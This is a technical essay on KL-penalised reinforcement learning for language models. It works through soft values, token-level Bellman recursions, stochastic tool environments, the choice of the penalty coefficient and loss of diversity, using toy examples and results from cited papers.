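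For the same average reward, soft value is higher when rewards vary. This makes more sense as a measure of what training has to work with than as an attitude to risk. If all three responses had a reward of 0.40, V would be 0.40 and training could not raise the expected reward. The more the rewards vary, the more training can gain by making the better responses more likely.

Still, this doesn't justify π*. An agent with exponential utility that could choose any policy would give C every time. It has a reason to stop at π* only if changing the policy is penalised, and the certainty equivalent doesn't explain that penalty.

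### Other divergences have other soft values

The duality between V and the KL penalty also holds for other convex penalties. Each penalty D(π) has its own soft value, the highest achievable E_π[r(y)] − D(π).

The table compares four penalties in the toy case, all with a coefficient of 1. The chi-squared divergence is the sum of (π(y) − π0(y))²/π0(y), and total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

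| Penalty | Best policy (A, B, C) | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.294, 0.285, 0.421 | 0.869 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.228, 0.120, 0.652 | 1.236 |
| Half the chi-squared divergence | 0.420, 0.400, 0.180 | 0.670 |
| Total variation | 0, 0, 1 | 2.050 |

The chi-squared figure is exactly the average reward plus half the variance, 0.40 + 0.27. This formula changes once some reward is more than β below the average, because the best policy then gives that response zero probability. The total variation penalty for moving a point of probability is the same whether it goes to a common response or a rare one. Moving a point to C raises the average reward by more than it raises the penalty, so the policy collapses to always giving C.

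All four soft values rise by c when every reward rises by c, so the arbitrary zero of the reward does not by itself favour KL, but the requirement about odds does. Under the KL penalty, the odds of C against B are 1.48 with or without A. Under the chi-squared penalty, they are 0.45, and deleting A raises them to 0.80. In Bayesian updating, deleting one option never changes the odds between the others, so anyone who wants fine-tuning to behave like an update on evidence has a reason to use KL(π‖π0). Someone who only wants the policy to stay near its starting point could reasonably choose the chi-squared divergence.

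### The argument that fine-tuning is inference

Korbak and colleagues give J a Bayesian derivation, but they also think reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. It treats the model as a way to choose the best action, whereas a language model is supposed to produce a range of good texts. Including the KL penalty in the reward makes J an expected reward, but that reward depends on the policy, and writing J this way doesn't explain why the penalty should be there.

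They see the main benefit as separating modelling from inference. Modelling means writing down the distribution one wants, and inference means producing samples from it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one inference method. Others include rejection sampling and more elaborate methods that steer the original model while it writes. A bad result can then occur because the target failed to capture what people wanted or because the training failed to reach the target. In a comment on the forum version of the paper, Korbak added that modelling is the more neglected half, since people rarely write down the target and analyse it.

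The separation is clean only if the model can represent the target. The model in the earlier example cannot distinguish B from C, so it has to keep their probabilities at five to one. Maximising J gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. Minimising the reversed divergence KL(π*‖π), which is also a reasonable way to approximate π*, gives 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12. The resulting models differ even though the target is the same and each objective is fully optimised.

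Their other argument is what they call a double dissociation. The term comes from the study of brain injuries, where researchers show that two abilities are separate by finding some patients who have lost only the first and others who have lost only the second. Reinforcement learning leads to degenerate text without divergence minimisation, but divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. Their example of the latter is the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which minimises the reversed divergence and gets results comparable to KL-penalised training. They conclude that the divergence minimisation accounts for the success.

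The second half has held up. Fan trained Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, on sampled responses weighted by exp(r/β). This method also minimises the reversed divergence, and it performed on par with standard baselines. The first half looks weaker than it did in 2022. The RLHF Book lecture shows a training run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with an automatic checker and no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture describes as healthy. The run shows that training without the penalty can be useful, at least when a program can check the answers. It does not refute the claim about collapse, because reward can rise while responses lose variety.

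Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account takes the reward model as given and offers little help with choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't explain the 2022 finding by Bai and others that expected reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the divergence during training. Their account may explain more of this finding than they claim. If rewards under π0 are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then π* gains σ²/β in reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. The square-root relationship therefore holds across the best policies for each β, although a real training run need not pass through them.

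### The replies

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the early work on learning from human preferences, disagreed most directly in the forum thread. He agreed that separating modelling from inference was valuable, but thought that in practice a model should often end up with zero entropy, because the best action is not random. If a user wants ten different attempts at a problem, each attempt can be rewarded for working given that the earlier ones failed. The attempts will then vary because a near-copy of a failed answer is worth little. He called staying close to the original distribution a hack. He was interested in the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

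Another reader objected to the premise that nobody would want a model to give only the best response, even if the reward were perfect. For someone who wants the shortest path through a maze, the shortest path is better than a spread over the ten shortest. Similarly, in the toy case, if the rewards are correct and one answer is needed, the 29% of π*'s responses that are A are wasted.

Jacob Hilton, another researcher in the thread, doubted that the exact form of the penalty mattered. He expected that, when training changes the policy only a little, any method that raises the reward while controlling the change would work, including one that limits each update and drops the penalty from the reward. Korbak answered that such methods still penalise divergence implicitly and so still update a prior. He is exactly right in the idealised case where each of k steps maximises reward minus η times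 the divergence from the previous policy. The policy after k steps is then proportional to π0(y) exp(k r(y)/η), which is π* for β = η/k. Stopping early is therefore equivalent to using a larger β, and never stopping leads to collapse.

Evidence suggests that the KL penalty does more than keep the policy varied. If that were its only use, an entropy bonus with no reference policy should work as well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that this approach struggles when the model trains on its own fresh responses, even though SimPO, a related method without a reference policy, succeeds on fixed sets of preference data.

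Korbak replied to Christiano that web text, which the original model learned to imitate, may already be roughly in line with human preferences. Training then only has to adjust the model, and the reward model only has to be accurate on text of that kind. He added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust the reward model blindly and should keep some prior. The prior does limit the damage from a bad reward, but the formula for π* doesn't account for uncertainty about r. Including that uncertainty by the rules of probability makes matters worse. Suppose C's reward is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The average of exp(2) and exp(4) is 31, the same as a known reward of 3.43 would give, so the uncertainty raises C's share of the target from 42% to 53%.

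Treating rewards as known has caused trouble elsewhere too. Korbak and colleagues base their derivation on control as inference, a general framework that treats choosing actions as Bayesian inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular version of this framework can perform poorly on very basic problems, where an agent has to consider how its actions affect what it will observe later, though a small modification fixes this.

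Another reply to Christiano defended staying close to the original model for its own sake. The reply treated it as very important that the trained policy correspond to some conditional of the original, meaning the original distribution restricted to cases where something holds. If feedback will never be good enough to reward a model for actually telling the truth, staying near existing data offers protection. And if the model's purpose is to predict the world, the feedback should only select which prediction to extract.

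Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop this view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of what its data-gathering process would record, and a prompt as a condition on those records. They count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as another way to impose a condition, though they are unsure that a model trained on human feedback is best understood as a predictor. A strict pass-or-fail condition fits this view well. If B and C both pass, B remains five times as probable as C, as in the original model. A graded reward fits less well, because their conditions concern things that could appear in the data, and O = 1 is only the outcome of the keep-or-discard lottery described above.

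Korbak thought the dispute depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. He conceded that for a decision-maker, staying close to the original distribution may have only instrumental value. In that case a trainer can still use J, but has to justify the penalty by its effects on training and on errors in the reward, and the soft value gives no separate reason for it.

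## Applying the bound to tokens and to tasks with chance events

The derivation treats a whole response as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time, and an agent that calls tools or talks to people also receives text that it did not write. When the model writes all the text itself, the bound carries over exactly to single tokens. When chance events outside the model affect the reward, J still cannot exceed V, but no policy can reach V, and the target distribution can give high probability to bad actions.

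### Splitting the divergence by token

Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and let a be the next token. Both models multiply token probabilities to get the probability of a response, so the log ratio of a response is a sum:

log(π(y)/π0(y)) = Σ_t log(π(a_t|s_t)/π0(a_t|s_t)).

Now average over responses from π. At a given prefix, the average of that prefix's term is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This gives the chain rule for KL:

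KL(π‖π0) = E_π[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π0(·|s_t))].

The prefixes come from π, so a disagreement at a prefix that the trained model never writes adds nothing. But small disagreements add up, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) use this rule to show that penalising whole responses and penalising tokens give the same objective, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones. The rule gives the size of the penalty, but differentiating each term with the prefixes held fixed misses part of the penalty's gradient.

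### The soft value of a partial response

The soft value of a prefix is the same log-average as before, taken over the ways π0 might finish the response:

V(s) = β log E_π0[exp(r(y)/β) | s].

For the bare prompt this is V. For a complete response it is r(y), because nothing remains to average over.

Now group the possible endings by their next token. The endings that begin with a contribute π0(a|s) times the average for the longer prefix, which is exp(V(s,a)/β), where V(s,a) is the soft value after adding a. So

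V(s) = β log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(V(s,a)/β).

This is the soft Bellman equation. Richard Bellman's original equation, from the 1950s, has a maximum where this one has a log-average. The calculation starts from the rewards of complete responses and works backwards to the prompt. At each prefix the equation has the same form as the definition of V, with V(s,a) in place of the reward, so the earlier derivation also gives the best next-token distribution:

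π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((V(s,a) − V(s))/β).

Multiplying this rule over all the tokens of a response gives the whole-response target, π0(y) exp((r(y) − V)/β), because every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels.

The toy case works as a two-token example. Suppose the first token is either a hedge, which can only lead to the vague response A, or the start of an answer, which leads to B or C. To match the old probabilities, π0 must hedge 70% of the time, and after starting an answer it must finish with B five times out of six. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and β = 1:

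| Prefix | Next token | π0 | Soft value afterwards | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Hedge | 0.700 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Prompt | Start of an answer | 0.300 | 1.725 | 0.706 |
| Start of an answer | Ending of B | 0.833 | 1 | 0.404 |
| Start of an answer | Ending of C | 0.167 | 3 | 0.596 |

The 1.725 is ln(0.833 × e + 0.167 × e³), and at the prompt the recursion gives V = ln(0.700 + 0.300 × e^1.725) = 0.869, as before. Multiplying the token probabilities also gives the same results as before, 0.706 × 0.404 = 0.285 for B and 0.706 × 0.596 = 0.421 for C. The divergences satisfy the chain rule too. The first token has a divergence of 0.350 nats and the second has 0.468 nats, but the second choice arises only 70.6% of the time, so the total is 0.350 + 0.706 × 0.468 = 0.680 nats.

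After the start of an answer, π0 earns 1.333 on average, less than the soft value of 1.725. The soft value is higher because it includes the gain from improving the later tokens too, minus the divergence this requires. A policy that used 1.333 to choose the first token would start an answer 62% of the time instead of 71%, and J would drop from 0.869 to 0.851.

The gap also splits by token. *Advantage Matching* expresses V minus J as β times the sum of π's per-token divergences from the best next-token rule, averaged over prefixes sampled from π. In the case just described, the entire gap of 0.017 comes from the first token.

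### Learning the value function

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the token rule without changing the language model. It trains a smaller model to predict the distribution of final rewards when the reference model completes a given prefix. To generate a response, it multiplies each candidate token's probability by the predicted average of exp(r/β) after that token. This is possible because the log-average formula for V(s) uses only the reference model's rewards and requires no backward calculation. The formula also lets one trained predictor work for any β.

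For each training example, the steered model writes up to a random point, the reference model finishes the text, and the predictor learns from the reward. This trains the predictor on the kind of prefix it will be given in use. Two rounds were enough, and a third brought no major improvement.

The main comparison is with controlled decoding (CD), an earlier method that steers by the reference model's average future reward. A small tree shows how badly this average can mislead. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model picks a path with reward 1 with probability 0.05, and otherwise a path with reward 0. The right branch's average reward is only 0.05, so CD becomes more likely to go left as β shrinks. But the steered model also chooses the path within the right branch, so it can pick the one with reward 1. The soft value takes this into account,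 and at β = 0.1 it is 0.70 for the right branch and 0.1 for the left.

Zhou and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter predictor to steer eight-billion-parameter Llama models (Meta's open-weight models) on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Reference accuracy (%) | CD | Q♯ | KL of CD | KL of Q♯ |
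|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracy gains over CD are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, but the divergence is less than half as large in every comparison. The smaller divergence probably comes from how the two formulas weight tokens. Suppose the reference model would succeed 90% of the time after one token and 50% of the time after another. At β = 0.1, the soft value multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.8. CD multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, so it diverges much more from the reference model to avoid the second token, even though later tokens could still lead to success.

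Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, avoid a separate value model. They show that the target gives a prefix its reference probability times exp((V(s) − V)/β). A well-trained policy therefore gives the soft values up to a constant. If we divide a prefix's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, β times the log of that ratio equals V(s) − V, and V is the same for every response to the prompt. Their method samples a group of responses to each prompt and cuts them all at the same random position. It then trains the policy so that the prefixes' probability ratios, scaled to sum to 1 within the group, match the exponentiated rewards, scaled the same way. V cancels in the scaling, so the method doesn't need to estimate it.

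On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 23% to 30%. GRPO, a widely used method that compares each response's reward with the average of its group, reached 26.6%, which is one question fewer. The text-generation results are better evidence for applying the objective to each token, because Choi and colleagues also tested a version that applies it only to whole responses. With Llama-3.2-3B as a helpful assistant, the token version scored 3.37, the whole-response version 2.56 and GRPO 2.01. On summaries, which are short, the two versions were about equal (3.35 and 3.40). These are the best of three runs for each method.

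The paper's theory fits its procedure only loosely. The paper proves that the objective recovers the soft values when the rewards enter as plain exponentials, but the procedure scales the exponentials within each group for stability, which changes what the objective recovers for partial responses. The procedure also replaces the reference model with the latest policy after every round, so the target keeps getting sharper and the effective β for the whole run shrinks.

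Brown and colleagues use the same link between policy and value at each token. They write V(s,a) as V(s) + β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)), so fitting the values also trains the policy. In tests on summaries and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter model, this method matched PPO, the standard algorithm for fine-tuning from human feedback, at maximising J. It also won more often than PPO when another language model compared the outputs.

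### When part of the trajectory is luck

In the tree, choosing the right branch makes sense because the model controls the last step. If a dice roll decided the last step, the right branch would be worth only 0.05, and going left, as CD does, would be correct. The right choice therefore depends on whether the randomness comes from the policy or from outside it, as with a search engine's results or a customer's reply. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes image-generating models that add random noise at nearly every step. That noise is part of the policy, so the token recursion applies to these models unchanged.

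Consider an agent with one decision. It can answer from memory for a sure reward of 1, or it can run an unreliable search that pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The reference policy does each half the time, and β = 1. A trajectory now consists of an action and an outcome, and the usual formulas give:

| Trajectory | Probability under π0 | Reward | exp(r) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
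| Answer from memory | 0.50 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.299 |
| Search succeeds | 0.05 | 4 | 54.598 | 0.601 |
| Search fails | 0.45 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.099 |

The average of exp(r) is 4.539, so the trajectory soft value is 1.513. The target puts probability 0.70 on searching, although the average reward for searching is only 0.4.

In the target, 86% of searches succeed, but in reality only 10% do, and no choice of actions can change that. An agent that copied the target's actions would search 70% of the time, succeed in 10% of those searches and receive an average reward of 0.580. Its J would be 0.497, worse than the untrained policy's 0.700.

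Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the fault. His framework gives every step its own optimality variable. Starting from the last step and working backwards, he computes the probability that all the remaining steps are optimal, given the current state. A state is whatever the agent's situation is at that point, such as the text so far. The logs of these probabilities are soft values, and they obey the recursion above when each action has only one possible result. When the next state s′ is random, Bayes' rule gives, for a reward that arrives at the end,

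V(s,a) = β log E_s′[exp(V(s′)/β)].

The formula therefore applies the same softened maximum to chance outcomes as to the agent's own choices. Levine calls the resulting values optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even if bad outcomes are likely. The search gets a value of ln(0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9) = 1.85, well above the sure reward of 1. Rare disasters barely affect the value. For example, an action that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01 has an average reward of about −8, but this formula values it at 1.99.

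In Levine's account, conditioning on success amounts to assuming that the agent controls the environment as well as its own actions, and incurs a divergence penalty for changing either. In the search example, the target's divergence from the reference is 1.19 nats, of which only 0.08 comes from changing the actions and 1.11 from changing the odds that a search succeeds.

### Holding the odds fixed

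Levine fixes the problem by restricting the variational family, which is the set of distributions that the bound may use to approximate the target. The restricted family includes only distributions in which the environment follows its true probabilities, so the agent can vary only its actions.

Repeating the derivation with this family gives J again. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that, with random transitions, the probability of a trajectory differs from the product of its action probabilities. The trajectory's probability also includes the environment's transition probabilities. These are the same under π and π0, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving π0(a)/π(a). J is still the expected reward minus β times the divergence of the actions, and by Jensen's inequality it is still a lower bound on V.

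Equality fails because Jensen's inequality is tight only if the reweighted exponential, [π0(a)/π(a)] exp(r/β), is the same for every trajectory. A successful search and a failed one begin with the same action, so they have the same ratio π0(a)/π(a), and their reweighted exponentials differ by a factor of e⁴ whatever the policy.

To find the best policy, the backward calculation has to average luck in the ordinary way:

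V(s,a) = E_s′[V(s′)], with V(s) = β log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(V(s,a)/β) as before.

The value of searching is now its true average, 0.4. The value at the start is ln(0.5 × e + 0.5 × e^0.4) = 0.744, and the best policy searches with probability 0.35.

| Policy | Probability of searching | Expected reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Copy of the target's actions | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.083 | 0.497 |
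| Best with the odds fixed | 0.35 | 0.787 | 0.043 | 0.744 |
| Always answer from memory | 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The highest possible J is 0.744, so about 0.77 of the distance to the trajectory soft value remains however long training lasts. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, uses the repaired recursion as its standard form.

The difference between the two ceilings depends heavily on β. At β = 10 the trajectory soft value is 0.74 and the best attainable J is 0.70. At β = 0.1 they are 3.70 and 0.93, and the agent almost always searches under the trajectory target but almost never does under the best policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which the agent has only one available action and a fair coin sets the reward to 0 or 1. The only possible policy has a J of 0.5, while the trajectory soft value is 0.62 at β = 1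 and 0.93 at β = 0.1.

The source of the excess is visible when β is large, because V then exceeds the average reward by roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β. In the search example, the variance under π0 is 0.81, but differences between the two actions account for only 0.09 of it. The other 0.72 comes from chance, and training cannot use it to raise the reward.

### Which training methods go wrong

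Maximising J by running the agent in its real environment handles chance correctly, because the sampled rewards occur with their true probabilities. Problems arise with methods that build the target from finished trajectories. Rejection sampling would keep every successful search, about 5% of the answers from memory and about 2% of the failed searches. A model trained to imitate the kept trajectories would search 70% of the time. Training on trajectories weighted by exp(r/β) has the same optimum. For agents, these methods and maximising J can therefore lead to opposite choices, whereas for text a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same policy under all of them, which makes it reasonable to call KL-penalised training a form of inference.

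The shortcut in Q♯ would fail in the same way, because a log-average of final rewards would give the search a value of 1.85. Zhou and colleagues restrict their theory to deterministic transitions, and Cohen and colleagues also state that their environment has no randomness.

A noisy grader also introduces chance, even when the model writes alone. If C's score varies at random, exponentiating each score before averaging inflates C's share of the target, as uncertainty about its reward did earlier. Averaging many scores for the same response before exponentiating removes most of the excess.

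Prompts also arrive by chance, and Levine notes that the naive posterior changes the distribution of starting states too. Suppose half the prompts have a soft value of 3 and half have 0. The highest average J across prompts is 1.5. A single log-average over all prompts and responses would give 2.36, because it gives more weight to prompts with higher soft value, as though the model could choose which questions people ask. We therefore have to compute V separately for each prompt and then take the ordinary average.

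Zhang's method for training agents does not use the trajectory target. At each step it compares an action's expected final reward with the average at that point, both measured under the model that generated the data, and it penalises divergence from that model. Random tool outputs add noise to the training signal but don't bias it. In the search example, the method gives the correct 35%. But over several steps its target policy differs from that of the repaired recursion, because ordinary expected rewards don't include the divergence at later steps. Zhang leaves large-scale tests to future work.

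### When J can reach V

A log-average of exponentials equals the plain average only when all the values are the same. So for J to reach the trajectory soft value, every outcome that can follow an action must leave the agent with the same soft value. Text that a model writes alone meets this condition because each token has exactly one result, the prefix with that token added. So does a calculator, or any other program that always returns the same output for the same input. Randomness is harmless if it doesn't affect how well the agent can do from there, as when a web page shows a different advertisement on each visit.

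The condition fails for an unreliable search, or for a conversation in which the person's mood affects whether the agent succeeds. It can also fail when the tools are deterministic, because Zhang's result for deterministic tools requires fixed initial conditions. If a database holds different records in different runs and the agent cannot see them before it queries, the contents are random from the agent's point of view.

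Discounting also makes the token recursion differ from the single log-average. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later values by a factor slightly below 1. Kang and colleagues do this because the early steps of image generation have little effect on the final picture. They show that the recursion's value lies between two log-averages, one that discounts the reward before exponentiating and one that discounts the final result. In the two-token example with a factor of 0.9, the recursion gives 0.750, and the two log-averages are 0.722 and 0.782.

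When chance events matter, the repaired recursion gives the maximum of J, and the formula in *Advantage Matching* still gives the shortfall from it. The agent that copied the target's actions falls short by 0.247, which is β times the divergence of its choices from the best policy's. This maximum is harder to estimate than the trajectory soft value because estimating it requires the average outcome of each action, and a finished trajectory shows only one outcome. A trainer who used the log-average of sampled rewards as the maximum would get 1.513 for the search task and wrongly conclude that even the best policy had covered less than half the distance to it.

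## Choosing the penalty coefficient and the reference policy

The trainer chooses β and π0, and both affect V and the target distribution. The examples here return to the three-response case, where the model writes everything itself and J can reach V.

### How β moves the target

Rewards and β enter the target only through the ratio r/β. Doubling β and every reward leaves π* unchanged and doubles J and V. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore a weak penalty when rewards differ by several points and a strong one when they differ by a few hundredths.

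| β | π* (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL(π*‖π0) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.671, 0.265, 0.065 | 0.459 | 0.003 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.524, 0.308, 0.168 | 0.812 | 0.116 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 0.294, 0.285, 0.421 | 1.549 | 0.680 | 0.869 |
| 0.5 | 0.031, 0.081, 0.888 | 2.745 | 2.367 | 1.562 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 3.000 | 2.996 | 2.700 |

As β grows, V falls towards the reference policy's average reward, 0.40. As β shrinks, V rises towards 3, the highest reward that π0 can reach.

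For a fixed policy, J is a straight line in β: it starts at the expected reward and falls with slope −KL(π‖π0). V is the highest of all these lines at each β, so its slope is that of the line it touches there. Differentiating V = β log Z gives the same answer:

dV/dβ = log Z − E_π*[r]/β = (V − E_π*[r])/β = −KL(π*‖π0).

At β = 1 the slope is −0.680. If β drops to 0.9 and the policy stays the same, J rises to 1.549 − 0.9 × 0.680 = 0.937. Re-optimising the policy for the new β raises J slightly further, to V = 0.946. Near β = 0, V closely follows J for the policy that always gives C, which is 3 − 2.996β. This accounts for the 2.700 in the last row.

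β also decides which response is the most common. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the target through ratios of this kind. Two responses are equally probable under π* when

β = (r(y2) − r(y1)) / (log π0(y1) − log π0(y2)).

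In the toy case, C overtakes B when β falls below 1.24 and overtakes A below 1.14, while B overtakes A only below 0.97. In one of the paper's simulations, one of two good answers had a higher reward than the other (1.0 against 0.75) but was less probable under the reference policy. The formula gives β = 0.132 as the point where the policy's preference switches, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

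### Reward and the square root of the divergence

The previous derivation of the square-root relationship assumed normally distributed rewards. For small changes it needs no such assumption. Write λ for 1/β and treat log Z as a function of λ. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard facts: the first derivative of log Z is the expected reward under π*, and the second is the variance of the reward under π*. Starting from λ = 0, where π* is π0 and the variance is σ²,

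- the gain in expected reward is about λσ²
- KL(π*‖π0) is about λ²σ²/2.

Eliminating λ leaves

reward gain ≈ σ √(2 KL(π*‖π0)).

In the toy case, σ is 0.735. At β = 10 the formula predicts a gain of 0.057, and the true gain is 0.059. At β = 1 it predicts 0.86, but the true gain is 1.15. The approximation fails at β = 1 because the best response is rare, so making it more common raises the variance, from 0.54 under π0 to 1.68 under the target. As β decreases further, the variance falls again, and the gain can never exceed 2.6.

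The bound predicts that reward gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and others found in training runs, but almost any smooth path away from π0 gives the same pattern. Suppose early training multiplies each response's probability by 1 + εf(y), with ε small. The reward changes in proportion to ε and the divergence in proportion to ε², so the gain follows the square root whichever responses the training favours. More exactly, the gain is ρσ√(2 KL), where ρ is the correlation between f and r under π0. The target distribution has ρ = 1, the highest possible value.

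At small divergences, reward that grows as the square root of the KL divergence is therefore very weak evidence that a run is near the optimum. The slope of reward against √KL is more informative. At the optimum it should be σ√2, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy, which is easy to measure by scoring samples from that policy. Square-root growth that persists at large divergences is also informative, because the optimal reward grows this way there only if the rewards are close to normally distributed.

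A training run can move along this curve with β fixed. In the idealised case from the earlier exchange with Hilton, k steps lead to the target for β/k. If the rewards are also normally distributed, the expected reward and √KL both grow in proportion to the number of steps.

### Coefficients in use

Published values of β differ by a factor of several hundred. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators with a pass-or-fail judge, uses 0.01 for generating images from text and 0.02 for editing them. The value for editing is higher because editing collapses more easily. Song and Zhu use 0.375 in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026).

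At the smallest of these values, the penalty is very weak relative to even small differences in reward. If two responses are equally probable under π0 and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the one with the higher reward is e^100, or about 10^43, times as probable under π*.

But the figures can't be compared without knowing the rest of each set-up. The reward scale matters, as noted above, and so does whether the code sums the divergence over tokens or averages it. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a coefficient on the average divergence per token is equivalent to a coefficient a thousand times smaller on the total divergence.

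GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, but it usually keeps the KL penalty as a separate term. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of μ, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)). Dividing the reward by this number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. The effective coefficient is therefore half of β at a success rate of 50% and about a tenth of β at 99%, so the penalty weakens as the model improves beyond 50%.

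### Pass-or-fail rewards

An automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one allows exact formulas. If the reference policy is correct with probability p, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Its success rate is

μ = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

For p = 10%:

| β | Success rate of π* | KL(π*‖π0) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
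| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 85.8% | 1.58 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 0.77 |

The divergence has an upper limit. As β goes to zero, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. This is the same distribution as the "Paris" model in the earlier example. Its divergence from π0 is −ln p, here ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

Dymetman argues that trainers should choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it. The formula is

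1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p/(1 − p)).

For the trained policy to be correct 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the reference is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. If the reference is already correct 90% of the time, β is infinite, so no training is needed. Comparing two starting models at the same β therefore means comparing runs with different target accuracies.

The same problem arises between prompts in a single run. At β = 0.1, the target solves a problem 99.96% of the time if the reference solves it one time in ten, 95.7% if one time in a thousand, and only 2.2% if one time in a million. Dymetman suggests estimating p, the reference's success rate, by checking a batch of its answers. This works for easy prompts, but when p = 0.1%, a batch of 64 will contain no correct answer about 94% of the time, which makes the estimate of β useless.

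The older way to adapt β is the controller described earlier, which holds the divergence near a target. This is sound in principle because KL(π*‖π0) falls steadily as β rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π* divided by β³, so each achievable divergence has exactly one β. With a checker, however, no optimum can reach some divergences. If every prompt has p = 10% and the target is 5 nats, the controller will keep lowering β while the optimum's divergence stays below 2.303 nats. If the policy ever does reach 5 nats, at least 2.7 of them come from shifts in probability among the correct answers or among the incorrect ones, which do not increase the reward.

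### Why training loses diversity

If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy π* as under the reference policy, because exp(r/β) multiplies both probabilities by the same number. So when all correct answers have the same reward, lowering the penalty coefficient β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

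GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from this, and from the exponential effect of small reward differences, that reinforcement learning reduces diversity because of its objective, and would do so even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula for π*. It correctly proves that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability, but wrongly infers that the model cannot collapse, since those probabilities can be negligible. In the toy case at β = 0.1, B has a probability of about one in 100 million and A about one in a trillion, so a million samples would almost certainly all be C.

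GX-Chen and colleagues are right about graded rewards, but their claim is weaker than it sounds when the reward is pass-or-fail. They call a target diverse if every high-reward response has high probability. By that standard, a lopsided reference gives a lopsided target, but the objective makes the target no more lopsided among correct answers than the reference was.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty coefficients and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that model almost never wrote a 2, the runs that settled on one answer favoured it more strongly than the optimum would.

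The same reasoning applies to a common complaint about training with checkers. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that single-attempt accuracy often improves while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, gets worse. But π* has a higher success rate than π0 on every prompt that π0 sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so its pass@k is also higher for every k. On the training prompts, a fall in pass@k must therefore come from a failure to reach π*. On new prompts, it can also come from poor generalisation.

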